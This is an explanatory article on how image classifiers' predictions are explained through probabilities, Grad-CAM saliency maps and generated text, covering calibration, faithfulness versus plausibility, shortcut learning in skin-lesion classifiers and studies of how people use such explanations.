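# Text explanations of image predictions, compared with saliency maps and probabilities

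## Three ways to explain an image prediction

A text explanation of an image prediction is a sentence or short passage that cites visible features of a picture to support an AI system's prediction about it. Most of these systems are image classifiers, which take an image's pixels as input and return one label from a fixed list. A label alone gives users little information, so developers usually add a probability, a heat map laid over the image or, increasingly, text.

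A classifier that chooses between two labels, "melanoma" (a dangerous skin cancer) and "nevus" (an ordinary mole), labels a photograph of a mole "melanoma". The user might see the label with a probability of 0.87. Or the user might see the photograph with a patch of red over the lesion, fading to blue towards the surrounding skin. This is a saliency map, a heat map marking the regions that some method scores as most important to the prediction. Or the user might read the explanation "Irregular border, several colours."

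In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from nevus in twelve photographs. Each participant got one kind of help: the prediction with the model's confidence, a saliency map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. The references to borders and colours come from the ABCDE rule, a checklist that doctors use: asymmetry, an irregular border, multiple colours, a diameter greater than a pencil eraser's, and evolution over time.

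### From scores to a probability

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of numbers called weights. Its developers give it images with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores higher. The developers don't write rules about features such as borders, so the network can use any pattern of pixels that separates the labels in the training images, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease.

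What comes out at the far end is one raw score per label, known as a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by their total, which makes them add up to 1. For label k, with logit zₖ:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (sum of exp(z) over all labels)

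Suppose the mole's logits are 2.4 for melanoma and 0.5 for nevus. Then exp(2.4) is about 11.02 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, for a total of 12.67. Melanoma's probability is 11.02 / 12.67 = 0.87, and nevus gets the remaining 0.13. *Neural Clamping* (2022), a paper on adjusting these probabilities, calls the winning label's probability the model's confidence, as does most of the field.

With two labels, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between the logits, here 1.9. Logits of 102.4 and 100.5 would give the same 0.87. The probability therefore shows how far melanoma outscored nevus, but not what in the image caused the gap. Softmax also does not guarantee that probabilities are calibrated, so predictions made at 0.87 may not be right 87% of the time.

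### From gradients to a saliency map

Xu and colleagues made their saliency maps with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), one of many methods for computing them. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks. These networks slide many small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector, or channel, produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern is present at each place. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers detect larger structures. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, because its patterns are the most meaningful ones that still have a position in the image.

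For the mole, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Run the photograph through the network. Keep the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer, and the raw melanoma score y from before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every number in every feature map, that is, how fast the melanoma score would rise if that one number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all positions in a map. This gives each channel k a single weight, αₖ. A large positive weight means that more of the channel's pattern pushes the score towards melanoma.
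4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together position by position, and set any negative total to zero. In symbols, the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where ReLU is the name for setting negatives to zero.
5. Stretch the small grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells, colour it, and lay it on top.

Suppose there are just two channels, one that responds to ragged dark edges, with weight 0.5, and one that responds to smooth even skin, with weight −0.4. On the rim of the mole, their activations might be 3 and 1, which gives 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, a warm spot on the map. On clear skin, they might be 0.2 and 2, which gives 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, and step 4 turns this into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want only evidence for the label, and they found that without this step the map sometimes highlights areas outside the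 object.

The saliency map is coarse because the grid in the networks they used was 14 by 14, so each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel square of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The map is also an approximation, because it uses one averaged weight per channel to represent the more complex computation after that layer. Still, both the saliency map and the probability are calculated from the classifier's own numbers, which may not be true of the sentence about borders.

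### Where the sentence comes from

A text generator produces one word at a time, based on the words so far and any other input its developers provide. The main question about any text explanation is therefore what input the generator received.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the classifier made the diagnosis. They then sent the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI that takes images and text as input and produces text. The instructions told it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person, follow the ABCDE rule, and skip any criterion without visual evidence. GPT-4V received none of the classifier's logits, feature maps or gradients. In a system like this one, an explanation such as "irregular border, several colours" describes what a second model finds in the picture after receiving the first model's answer. If the classifier had answered "nevus",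 the same instructions would have asked GPT-4V to explain why the mole was a nevus.

Other designs tie the text more closely to the classifier. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built a chest X-ray system in which one image-processing network feeds both the classifying layer and the text generator, which also receives the predicted label. The generator learned its phrasing from explanations in real radiology reports. The text and the prediction start from the same features, but the training doesn't force the generator to use the ones that decided the label. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes software that scores the image for clinical signs of melanoma and a language model that turns the scores into a report. A single vision-language model can also give both an answer and its reasons in one reply.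 All of these designs can show the user the same four words.

### Faithful, plausible, factually correct

Such a sentence can have three merits that are easily confused. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of them. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

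Kayser and colleagues call an explanation factually correct if what it states about the image is true. For their study, three radiologists rated this on a seven-point scale by looking at the X-rays. A panel cannot rate faithfulness this way. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Suppose a small paper ruler lies against the mole in the photograph. Clinicians use rulers to record size and, as *CAMEO* (2026) notes, they measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside cancers in training photographs. A network can learn this association. Suppose this one did, and the ruler accounts for the whole gap between 2.4 and 0.5, so removing it from the picture lowers the melanoma probability to one half. The mole does have an irregular border and several colours, so the sentence is true and a doctor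 would agree with it, but it mentions nothing that the classifier used. The saliency map might not reveal the ruler either, because when a grid of 14 by 14 cells is stretched and smoothed, the ruler and lesion can fall under the same red patch.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they have found it repeatedly in skin classifiers, though usually in a less extreme form. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examined what individual units inside a melanoma classifier respond to. Some responded to accepted signs of melanoma, such as irregular streaks. Others responded to a measuring scale, blue sticking plasters or reddened skin. The scale counted only slightly more towards melanoma than towards the alternative, while plasters and red skin counted strongly against melanoma. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues,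 2025) traces the plaster effect to the data, in which plasters appear mostly beside benign lesions. Pen marks on the skin have the opposite effect. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* recounts an earlier finding that they raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, which led to more false alarms.

Evidence from altered images is firmer than evidence from looking at units, because it shows that changing the image changes the prediction. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) added red to the photographs, and the share of melanomas that their classifier caught fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. Its accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as one would expect if redness counted as a sign of "not melanoma". In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut by inserting the image of a microscope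 lens into a chosen share of the melanoma training pictures. The larger the share, the more the trained network relied on the lens. This shows how readily a network learns a shortcut, but not how common shortcuts are in practice.

Realistically, then, a classifier relies partly on shortcuts and partly on proper signs, so an explanation of its prediction can be partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. If the border supplied a third of the melanoma score and the ruler the rest, "irregular border" would be partly faithful but would leave out the ruler, which contributed more.

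The three merits can come in almost any combination, as some variations on the mole show.

| Sentence | What drove the melanoma score | Factually correct | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Irregular border, several colours" | The ruler | Yes | Yes | No |
| "There is a ruler beside the mole" | The ruler | Yes | No, not as a reason for cancer | Yes |
| "Bluish-white film over the centre", when there is none | The ruler | No | Yes, to a reader who cannot check | No |
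| "Irregular border", when the border is smooth but a hair crosses it | A border-detecting channel that the hair set off | No | Yes | Largely |

The hair case is unusual because the statement is false about the mole but is a fair description of what happened in the network. A developer looking for the cause of a mistake would find that description useful.

A text explanation can give plausible reasons for a wrong prediction. In one case that Xu and colleagues print, the classifier called a nevus a melanoma, and GPT-4V gave reasons for that label, including that one half of the mole did not match the other. The mole was a benign type that looks abnormal, so the reasons had some basis in the image. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations in their study rarely contained a wholly invented clinical sign. More often, the explanations were based on criteria that were only partly met or hard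 to see, which a lay reader would struggle to detect.

### Reporting the mechanism or justifying the answer

Explanations of the GPT-4V type may have a purpose other than faithfulness. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), which describes an early system that wrote sentences about bird photographs, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An introspection explanation describes how the model arrived at its output, such as that a bird is a Western Grebe "because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence fits the output, such as that the bird is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues chose to produce justifications because they thought people without detailed knowledge of computer vision would find them more useful.

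For the mole, an introspection explanation would mention the ruler, or at least the channel that responds to rulers, while "irregular border, several colours" would be a good justification. An introspection explanation has to be faithful to how the classifier made its prediction. A justification only has to be true of the image and relevant to the label, so it can be good without revealing anything about the classifier. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu, one of Kayser's co-authors, that makes the same distinction between describing a model's decision-making and giving a sound argument for the answer.

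A justification can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its prediction. A user who reads "irregular border" can look at the border, and if it is irregular, that is evidence about the mole regardless of how the model classified it. But justifications and accounts of the model's mechanism both use the word "because", so a reader can mistake one for the other. A reader who takes a justification for an account of the mechanism will conclude that the classifier classifies moles by their borders and can be trusted with the next one. If it actually relied on a ruler in the photograph, it may fail on a photograph without one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with reasons that the judge believes are the model's own. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible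 outcome in that case.

Good results with users don't prove that an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer. For example, a system could explain its answers about a text by highlighting random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Conversely, a sentence correctly stating that the system relied on a ruler in the image might puzzle a patient and change nothing.

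Two questions remain, and each needs its own kind of test. The first is whether the text describes the model, which can be tested by changing the features it names and checking whether the prediction changes. The second is whether the text helps people decide, which can be tested by checking whether people judge the mole correctly more often when they see the sentence with the label than when they see the label alone, including when the label is wrong.

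## How far probabilities and saliency maps go, and what words add

A probability, a saliency map and a text explanation each leave out most of what the other two contain. Researchers have tested probabilities and saliency maps rigorously, and the results provide a standard for judging text explanations.

### What each form can express

A probability is a single figure for the whole image. It does not show what produced the prediction, but it does show how uncertain the classifier is. A user who sees 0.55 knows that the classifier gave its answer only slightly more probability than all the alternatives combined. The saliency map for that prediction can look as vivid as the map for a prediction at 0.99, because software usually rescales each map to fill the colour range.

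A saliency map adds location but doesn't show which property of the highlighted spot mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but it did not show whether the network had used their colour, their shape or both. Maps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body. Similarly, the maps for a network that estimated people's ages highlighted the eye region for both a small child and someone over sixty, although the network had used large irides for the child and heavy wrinkles for the older person. The mole's border, colour and texture share the same few cells of the map, so the map can't separate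 them.

Other features have no location for a map to highlight. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) points out that contrast and lighting belong to the image as a whole. Asymmetry is a relation between two halves of a mole, and a map that highlights both halves looks the same whether the network compared them or used each separately. Radiologists recognise a collapsed lung partly by the missing lung pattern near the chest wall, but a heat map can't show that a spot matters because something is missing there.

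A single saliency map also doesn't show that different parts of an image can each be enough for the network's prediction. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence with the rest removed. For one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions were each enough. In their widest search, about three in ten images had two to five such regions, with no two sharing more than one patch.

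Words can express comparisons ("the left half is darker than the right"), absences ("no lung markings at the edge") and alternatives ("either the head or the wing would have been enough"). Their main drawback is that they are less precise.

| What a user may want to know | Probability | Saliency map | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sure the model is | Yes | No | Only if the text includes it |
| Where the evidence lies | No | Yes, coarsely | Roughly ("upper edge") |
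| Whether colour, shape or texture mattered | No | No | Yes |
| Asymmetry, contrast or comparison | No | No | Yes |
| Something missing | No | No | Yes |
| How much a feature counted | No | By region, not by property | Roughly ("mainly") |

"Irregular" covers both a slight notch and a ragged outline, and "several colours" may mean two browns or a mixture of brown, black and blue. A dermatologist would treat these as different findings. The vagueness also makes the sentence hard to refute, because a reader can find some irregularity in the border of almost any mole. The table covers only what each form can express, and a sentence can name a property that had no effect on the prediction.

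### Checking a probability against outcomes

Anyone with enough labelled images can check a classifier's probabilities without understanding the network. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains it in three steps. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. Then average the differences over the bins, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

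ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Pavlovic's example has nine images of cats, dogs and toads and five bins of equal width. The two lowest bins are empty.

| Bin | Confidences | Share right | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 3 of 4 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
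| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 2 of 3 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

The ECE is (2/9 × 0.045) + (4/9 × 0.0625) + (3/9 × 0.200) = 0.104, so confidence and accuracy differ by about ten percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the top bin and slightly underconfident in the middle one.

A known fault of ECE is that it depends on the number of bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18 (counting 0.70 in the lower of its two possible bins). Another fault is that a model can have a low ECE without being useful. If 70% of the moles in a collection are harmless, a model that outputs "nevus, 0.7" for every image has an ECE of zero but never detects a melanoma.

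Checking calibration also can't reveal a shortcut that still works on the test images. Suppose a classifier relies on rulers to identify melanomas, and rulers appear with melanomas as often in the test photographs as they did in training. Its probabilities may be perfectly calibrated on those photographs, but they will be wrong at a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler or never uses one.

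*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image classifiers are underconfident, whereas the standard finding for years had been that neural networks are overconfident. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs with a thousand labels, a recent network called ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly, but its confidence was too low, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The Vision Transformer, an older design, classified only 81.8% correctly but had a lower ECE of 0.038.

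Developers can correct much of this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen using labelled images. Dividing the mole's logits by 2 reduces the gap between them from 1.9 to 0.95 and lowers the melanoma probability from 0.87 to 0.72. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the gap and raises the probability to 0.98. Melanoma remains the predicted class in both cases. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. The procedure doesn't change how the network processes the image, so the probability can change while the reasons for the answer stay the same.

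The correction works less well when later images differ from those used to choose it. Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For a recent network called EVA, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction at the two highest levels, adding 0.018 and 0.034 to the ECE. The pattern on everyday photographs also did not hold on four biomedical collections, including skin images and X-rays, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new. A clinic therefore needs to test calibration on images from its own kind of patient.

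A vision-language model can also write a probability into its answer, as in "I am about 80% sure". This figure is generated text, so it need not match any probability inside the model. Users can still check it the same way, by collecting the answers marked "80%" and counting how many were right. Hekler and colleagues studied the probabilities that classifiers compute, so their results don't show how reliable written figures are.

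### Does a saliency map depend on the model?

A saliency map can't be checked against outcomes as a probability can, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) instead proposed a minimum requirement that if the network changes drastically, its maps should change too. One reason for concern was that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network.

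Their main test runs as follows.

1. Compute a saliency map for an image with a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until nothing that the network learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a related test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. These labels had no relation to what the images showed, so the network's maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

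Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also barely changed. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The positive and negative signs in its map scrambled almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird. A developer judging that map by eye might have accepted it as an explanation of a network that no longer worked.

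Later work has weakened the case for using the test to choose between methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues point out that the test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a map of pure noise, which changes completely each time, gets an excellent score.

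They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the weights of the upper layers are randomised. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use the lake, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map leaves it blank in both cases. In a different test, they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and checked how the prediction changed. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test but worse under randomisation.

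Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good map must depend on the network's weights, but they argue that a method can fail the test for other reasons and that passing it is weak evidence of quality. Researchers still use the test as a first check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new transformer design changed greatly when its weights were randomised.

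### Limits that mathematics sets

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what people can infer from methods that score each feature of an input. It studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an image and its average output for some baseline, such as an all-black image. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

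A case with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose a melanoma score depends only on the redness of the skin, from 0 to 1. The baseline has redness 0 and score 0. The photograph has redness 0.8 and score 1. Completeness then forces redness to get an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1. Yet at least three different classifiers fit this description:

- The score rises steadily with redness, so a little more red would raise it.
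- The score reached 1 at redness 0.5 and has been flat since, so a little more red would change nothing.
- The score peaked at 2 at redness 0.5 and has been falling since, so a little more red would lower it.

The attribution is the same for all three. The theorem extends this to models with many features, provided that they are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. If a rule uses only the attribution to distinguish two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, its rates of correct detection and correct rejection can't be guaranteed to add up to more than 1, which is the sum a coin toss achieves.

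This is a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained convolutional networks on three collections of small images and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied individual pixels. All five methods they tried performed close to guessing, including plain gradients, to which the theorem doesn't apply. They didn't test Grad-CAM, and the theorem doesn't cover it either, because Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence and its values don't add up in the required way. A single pixel is also much smaller than the patches users look at. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt that a pixel's score measures a precise effect than to doubt that a map shows roughly which area mattered.

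The proposed remedy is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. This can take many runs. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, assuming the model's output can't change too steeply.

Another theorem applies to words as well as maps. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated, and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. For example, irregular borders and multiple colours often occur together, so a developer who trains a classifier twice may get one copy that relies more on the border and another, equally accurate, that relies more on colour. A faithful ranking has to change between the copies, so it is unstable. A ranking that stays the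 same is wrong about one of them, and a ranking that ties the two features is incomplete. The explanation "mainly the irregular border" ranks the features in words, so the theorem applies to it too. "Irregular border, several colours" avoids the problem only because it doesn't state which feature counted more.

### Pointing at disease

Researchers can at least check whether a saliency map marks the place where an expert would look. The main benchmark for chest X-rays is CheXlocalize, for which two radiologists outlined each abnormality and three others marked the same images separately. Radiologists beat all seven saliency methods it covers, of which Grad-CAM generally did best. Grad-CAM trailed the radiologists most on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a 14-by-14 grid stretched over a large X-ray.

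Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) used the same X-rays in *Beyond Diagnosis* to test whether vision-language models can locate an abnormality in words. They drew an 8-by-8 grid over each image, told the model which abnormality was present, and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. An answer normally counted as a hit if at least half of the cell lay inside the radiologists' outline of the abnormality. For the saliency map and the human readers, the most representative point had to fall inside the outline.

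| Who or what chose the location | Average hit rate over nine abnormalities |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM map of a dedicated classifier | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, a medical model | 17.7% |
| Random choice | 11.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Only 6.3% of GPT-5's answers were anatomically implausible, though in one case it placed a collapsed lung in the shoulder. GPT-4 scored 89.1% on enlarged hearts by repeatedly choosing cells near the centre of the image, where the heart is. A phrase such as "in the centre of the chest" can therefore be correct because of general knowledge of anatomy, without showing that the model found anything in that particular X-ray.

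Vision-language models can also produce heat maps, but some are poor. *XBench* (2025) reports average hit rates of 7.4% for CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, and 9.1% for BioMedCLIP, a biomedical version. BioMedCLIP's maps located 42.5% of enlarged hearts but none of the nodules. Models trained to link words more closely to image regions did much better and were also better at recognising the diseases.

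A saliency map that misses the radiologists' outline may come from a bad saliency method, or it may faithfully show that the network relies on the wrong part of the image. If a network recognises collapsed lungs by the tubes that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map ought to highlight the tube. Agreement with radiologists therefore makes a map plausible but doesn't establish that it is faithful.

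Evidence suggests that models often don't need the region that an expert would mark. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an experiment that covered the region marked by a radiologist and checked whether the model's answer changed. On 276 X-rays with one marked region, the answer changed in 37.6% of cases for Gemma-4-26B, 35.3% for MedGemma-1.5-4B and 13.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B. When the answer stayed the same, the model may have ignored the image or found evidence elsewhere in it. Either way, a map or a sentence pointing to the right place could easily give the wrong impression of what the answer depended on.

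### What people learn from a saliency map

Even an accurate map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Before each prediction, participants studied twelve similar photographs and saw whether the network had got them right. The half who also saw saliency maps for these examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without maps, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Showing the network's scores for its top ten labels made no significant difference.

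The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They avoided images with very high or very low scores, and the network was wrong on eight of the fourteen photographs. Participants greatly overestimated how often the network would be right, predicting 79.4% of its successes but only 36.7% of the cases where it missed an animal. The maps also changed what people noticed. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs and ears, made up 83.9% of the features mentioned by participants who had seen maps, compared with 54.6% for the other participants, who wrote more about things like colour and background. If the network did depend on colour or background, the maps would have drawn people's attention away from the cause.

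An earlier experiment found even less benefit. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether a network relied more on the object in a picture or on a caption printed on it. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Shitole and colleagues replaced the single saliency map with a richer diagram, which showed several regions that were each enough for the prediction and how far the confidence fell when each region lost a patch. In a study with 100 participants, people who saw the diagram were significantly better than those who saw saliency maps at judging which of two partly covered images would get the higher score.

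Achtibat and colleagues developed a method to show what a network responds to in an image, as well as where. It splits a saliency map into separate maps for individual channels of the network. Beside each one, it shows pieces of other images in which that channel mattered most. For the woodpecker, this revealed channels for red spots, black eyes and dotted plumage, with the dots contributing most. The researchers then tested the method on two networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black frame around the photograph. Participants judged from the explanations whether the frame had affected a prediction. With the new method, they recognised 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of those where it hadn't, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM. However, they rated the new explanations the least clear of all those tested.

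The method produces pictures without names. Achtibat and colleagues chose the names "red spot" and "black eyes" after looking at the examples, and they describe this as their subjective understanding. Any system that turns a network's internal features into words has to include this step, and an error in it can make an otherwise faithful explanation misleading.

### Which checks a sentence allows

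Defenders of saliency maps can fairly reply that a map at least comes from the model. The gradients and activations behind it are facts about the network, even if people misread them, and anyone with access to the network can repeat the calculation. The case for probabilities is that people can use them without understanding the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, use this argument against after-the-fact explanations in general. They argue that if a simplified account matched a model completely, people could already understand the model, so an account of a model that remains opaque must either differ from it or match it to an unknown degree. They would rather have experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

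That approach gives solid evidence about how often a system is right, but it is less useful for judging a doctor's individual case. It also requires outcome data from patients like the doctor's.

Some of the checks used for probabilities and saliency maps also work for text explanations. Experts can count how many of an explanation's statements are true of the image, much as they would count how many predictions at a given confidence are correct. If the explanation names a location, they can compare it with a radiologist's outline. Both checks test only whether the text is right about the image, so an explanation could pass them every time without describing how the classifier made its prediction.

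The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but its result depends on the system's design. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V received only the photograph and the classifier's label. If all the classifier's weights were replaced with random numbers and the label happened to stay the same, GPT-4V's input would not change, so the system's design guarantees that the explanation fails the test. In the X-ray system by Kayser and colleagues, the text generator receives the same internal features as the classifying layer. Randomising those features would probably change the text, but the objection of Binder and colleagues applies here too, because garbled text would also count as a change.

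The remedy Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to query the model repeatedly, which works better with text explanations than with saliency maps. A red patch over the mole covers the border, the colours and perhaps the ruler, so a tester doesn't know which to alter. If the explanation is "irregular border", the tester can smooth the border, leave the colours and the ruler unchanged, and see whether the melanoma probability falls.

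## Systems that write an explanation for a given prediction

Whether "irregular border" passes such a test depends largely on what information about the classifier reached the text generator and what the generator's training rewarded. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) sorts existing designs by whether one model or two produce the prediction and the explanation, and by which comes first. In most of the systems it lists, the prediction comes first and the generator has to explain it.

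### Rewarding sentences that fit one species

Hendricks and colleagues wanted their 2016 bird system to write sentences that were both true of the photograph and specific to the species. An ordinary caption often fits more than one species. A large bird with a white neck and a black back, sitting in the water, could be a western grebe or a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species is specific, but it may include features that the bird in the photograph lacks, such as the red spot that many downy woodpeckers have on the head.

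The system writes a sentence in three steps.

1. A bird classifier, which names the right species for 84% of photographs, turns the picture into 8,192 numbers, taken from the layer just before its output.
2. The predicted species becomes a second list of numbers, which summarises the sentences people wrote about that species.
3. A recurrent network, which builds a sentence word by word while updating an internal memory, combines both lists with the words so far and computes a probability for every possible next word. The system draws a word according to these probabilities and repeats the step.

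The generator receives the classifier's features and answer, but not the weights of the final layer, which determined how much each feature counted towards that answer.

The training data were 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with five sentences for each photograph. People wrote the sentences to describe the birds, not to explain why a bird belonged to a species. XAITK's *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, a summary of the software, presents this as an advantage because descriptions are easier to obtain than expert explanations.

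Training combines two goals. The relevance loss penalises the generator for giving a low probability to the next word of a human sentence:

relevance loss = −(1/N) × sum of log p(next word | words so far, image, species)

N is the number of examples processed together. The loss for a word is 0.69 if the model assigns the right word a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it assigns 0.05.

The discriminative loss brings in another network, which guesses the species from a sentence alone. The generator samples a whole sentence, and its reward R is the probability that this sentence classifier gives to the correct species. The complete loss is

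total loss = relevance loss − λ × E[R]

where E[R] is the average reward over the sentences the generator might produce, and λ sets how much specificity counts. Ordinary training can't handle this term directly, because drawing a word is a jump from one option to another, with no slope to follow. Hendricks and colleagues used a standard technique from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE, which relies on the identity

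gradient of E[R] = E[R × gradient of log p(sentence)]

During training, the system samples a sentence and makes it more probable in proportion to its reward. Suppose that for a picture of a grebe it samples "a bird with a red eye and a pointed beak", with a reward of 0.6, and then "a large black and white bird", with a reward of 0.05. The system reinforces the first sentence twelve times as strongly as the second.

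Training rewards the generator for mentioning features that distinguish the species in people's sentences. If people often mention a grebe's red eye, mentioning it increases the generator's reward, even if the bird classifier relied entirely on the neck.

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions. One measure, CIDEr, scores how many phrases a sentence shares with human descriptions of the same photograph, giving more weight to rare phrases. For another, the species rank, they ranked all 200 species by how closely the human sentences about each one matched the generated sentence, and recorded the position of the correct species. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five systems' sentences for each of 91 photographs by how well they explained the classification.

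| What the generator received | Reward for specificity | CIDEr (higher is better) | Species rank, 1–200 (lower is better) | Bird watchers' average rank, 1–5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | No | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image only | No | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Image and species | No | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image only | Yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image and species | Yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

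The full system came first on every measure. But the two expert bird watchers gave it an average rank of 2.78, and the version that had no access to the photograph came second with 2.92, a gap small enough to be chance. They thus rated general knowledge about a species almost as highly as an account of the particular picture.

The researchers also gave the generator wrong labels. With the right label, it described a cliff swallow as having a black crown, a brown wing and a white breast. With the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, it described the same bird as having "a red belly and a blue head". The photograph still had some influence. When an orange and black oriole was labelled as a bunting, the generator described it as red and yellow, close to its real colours, but added a green head.

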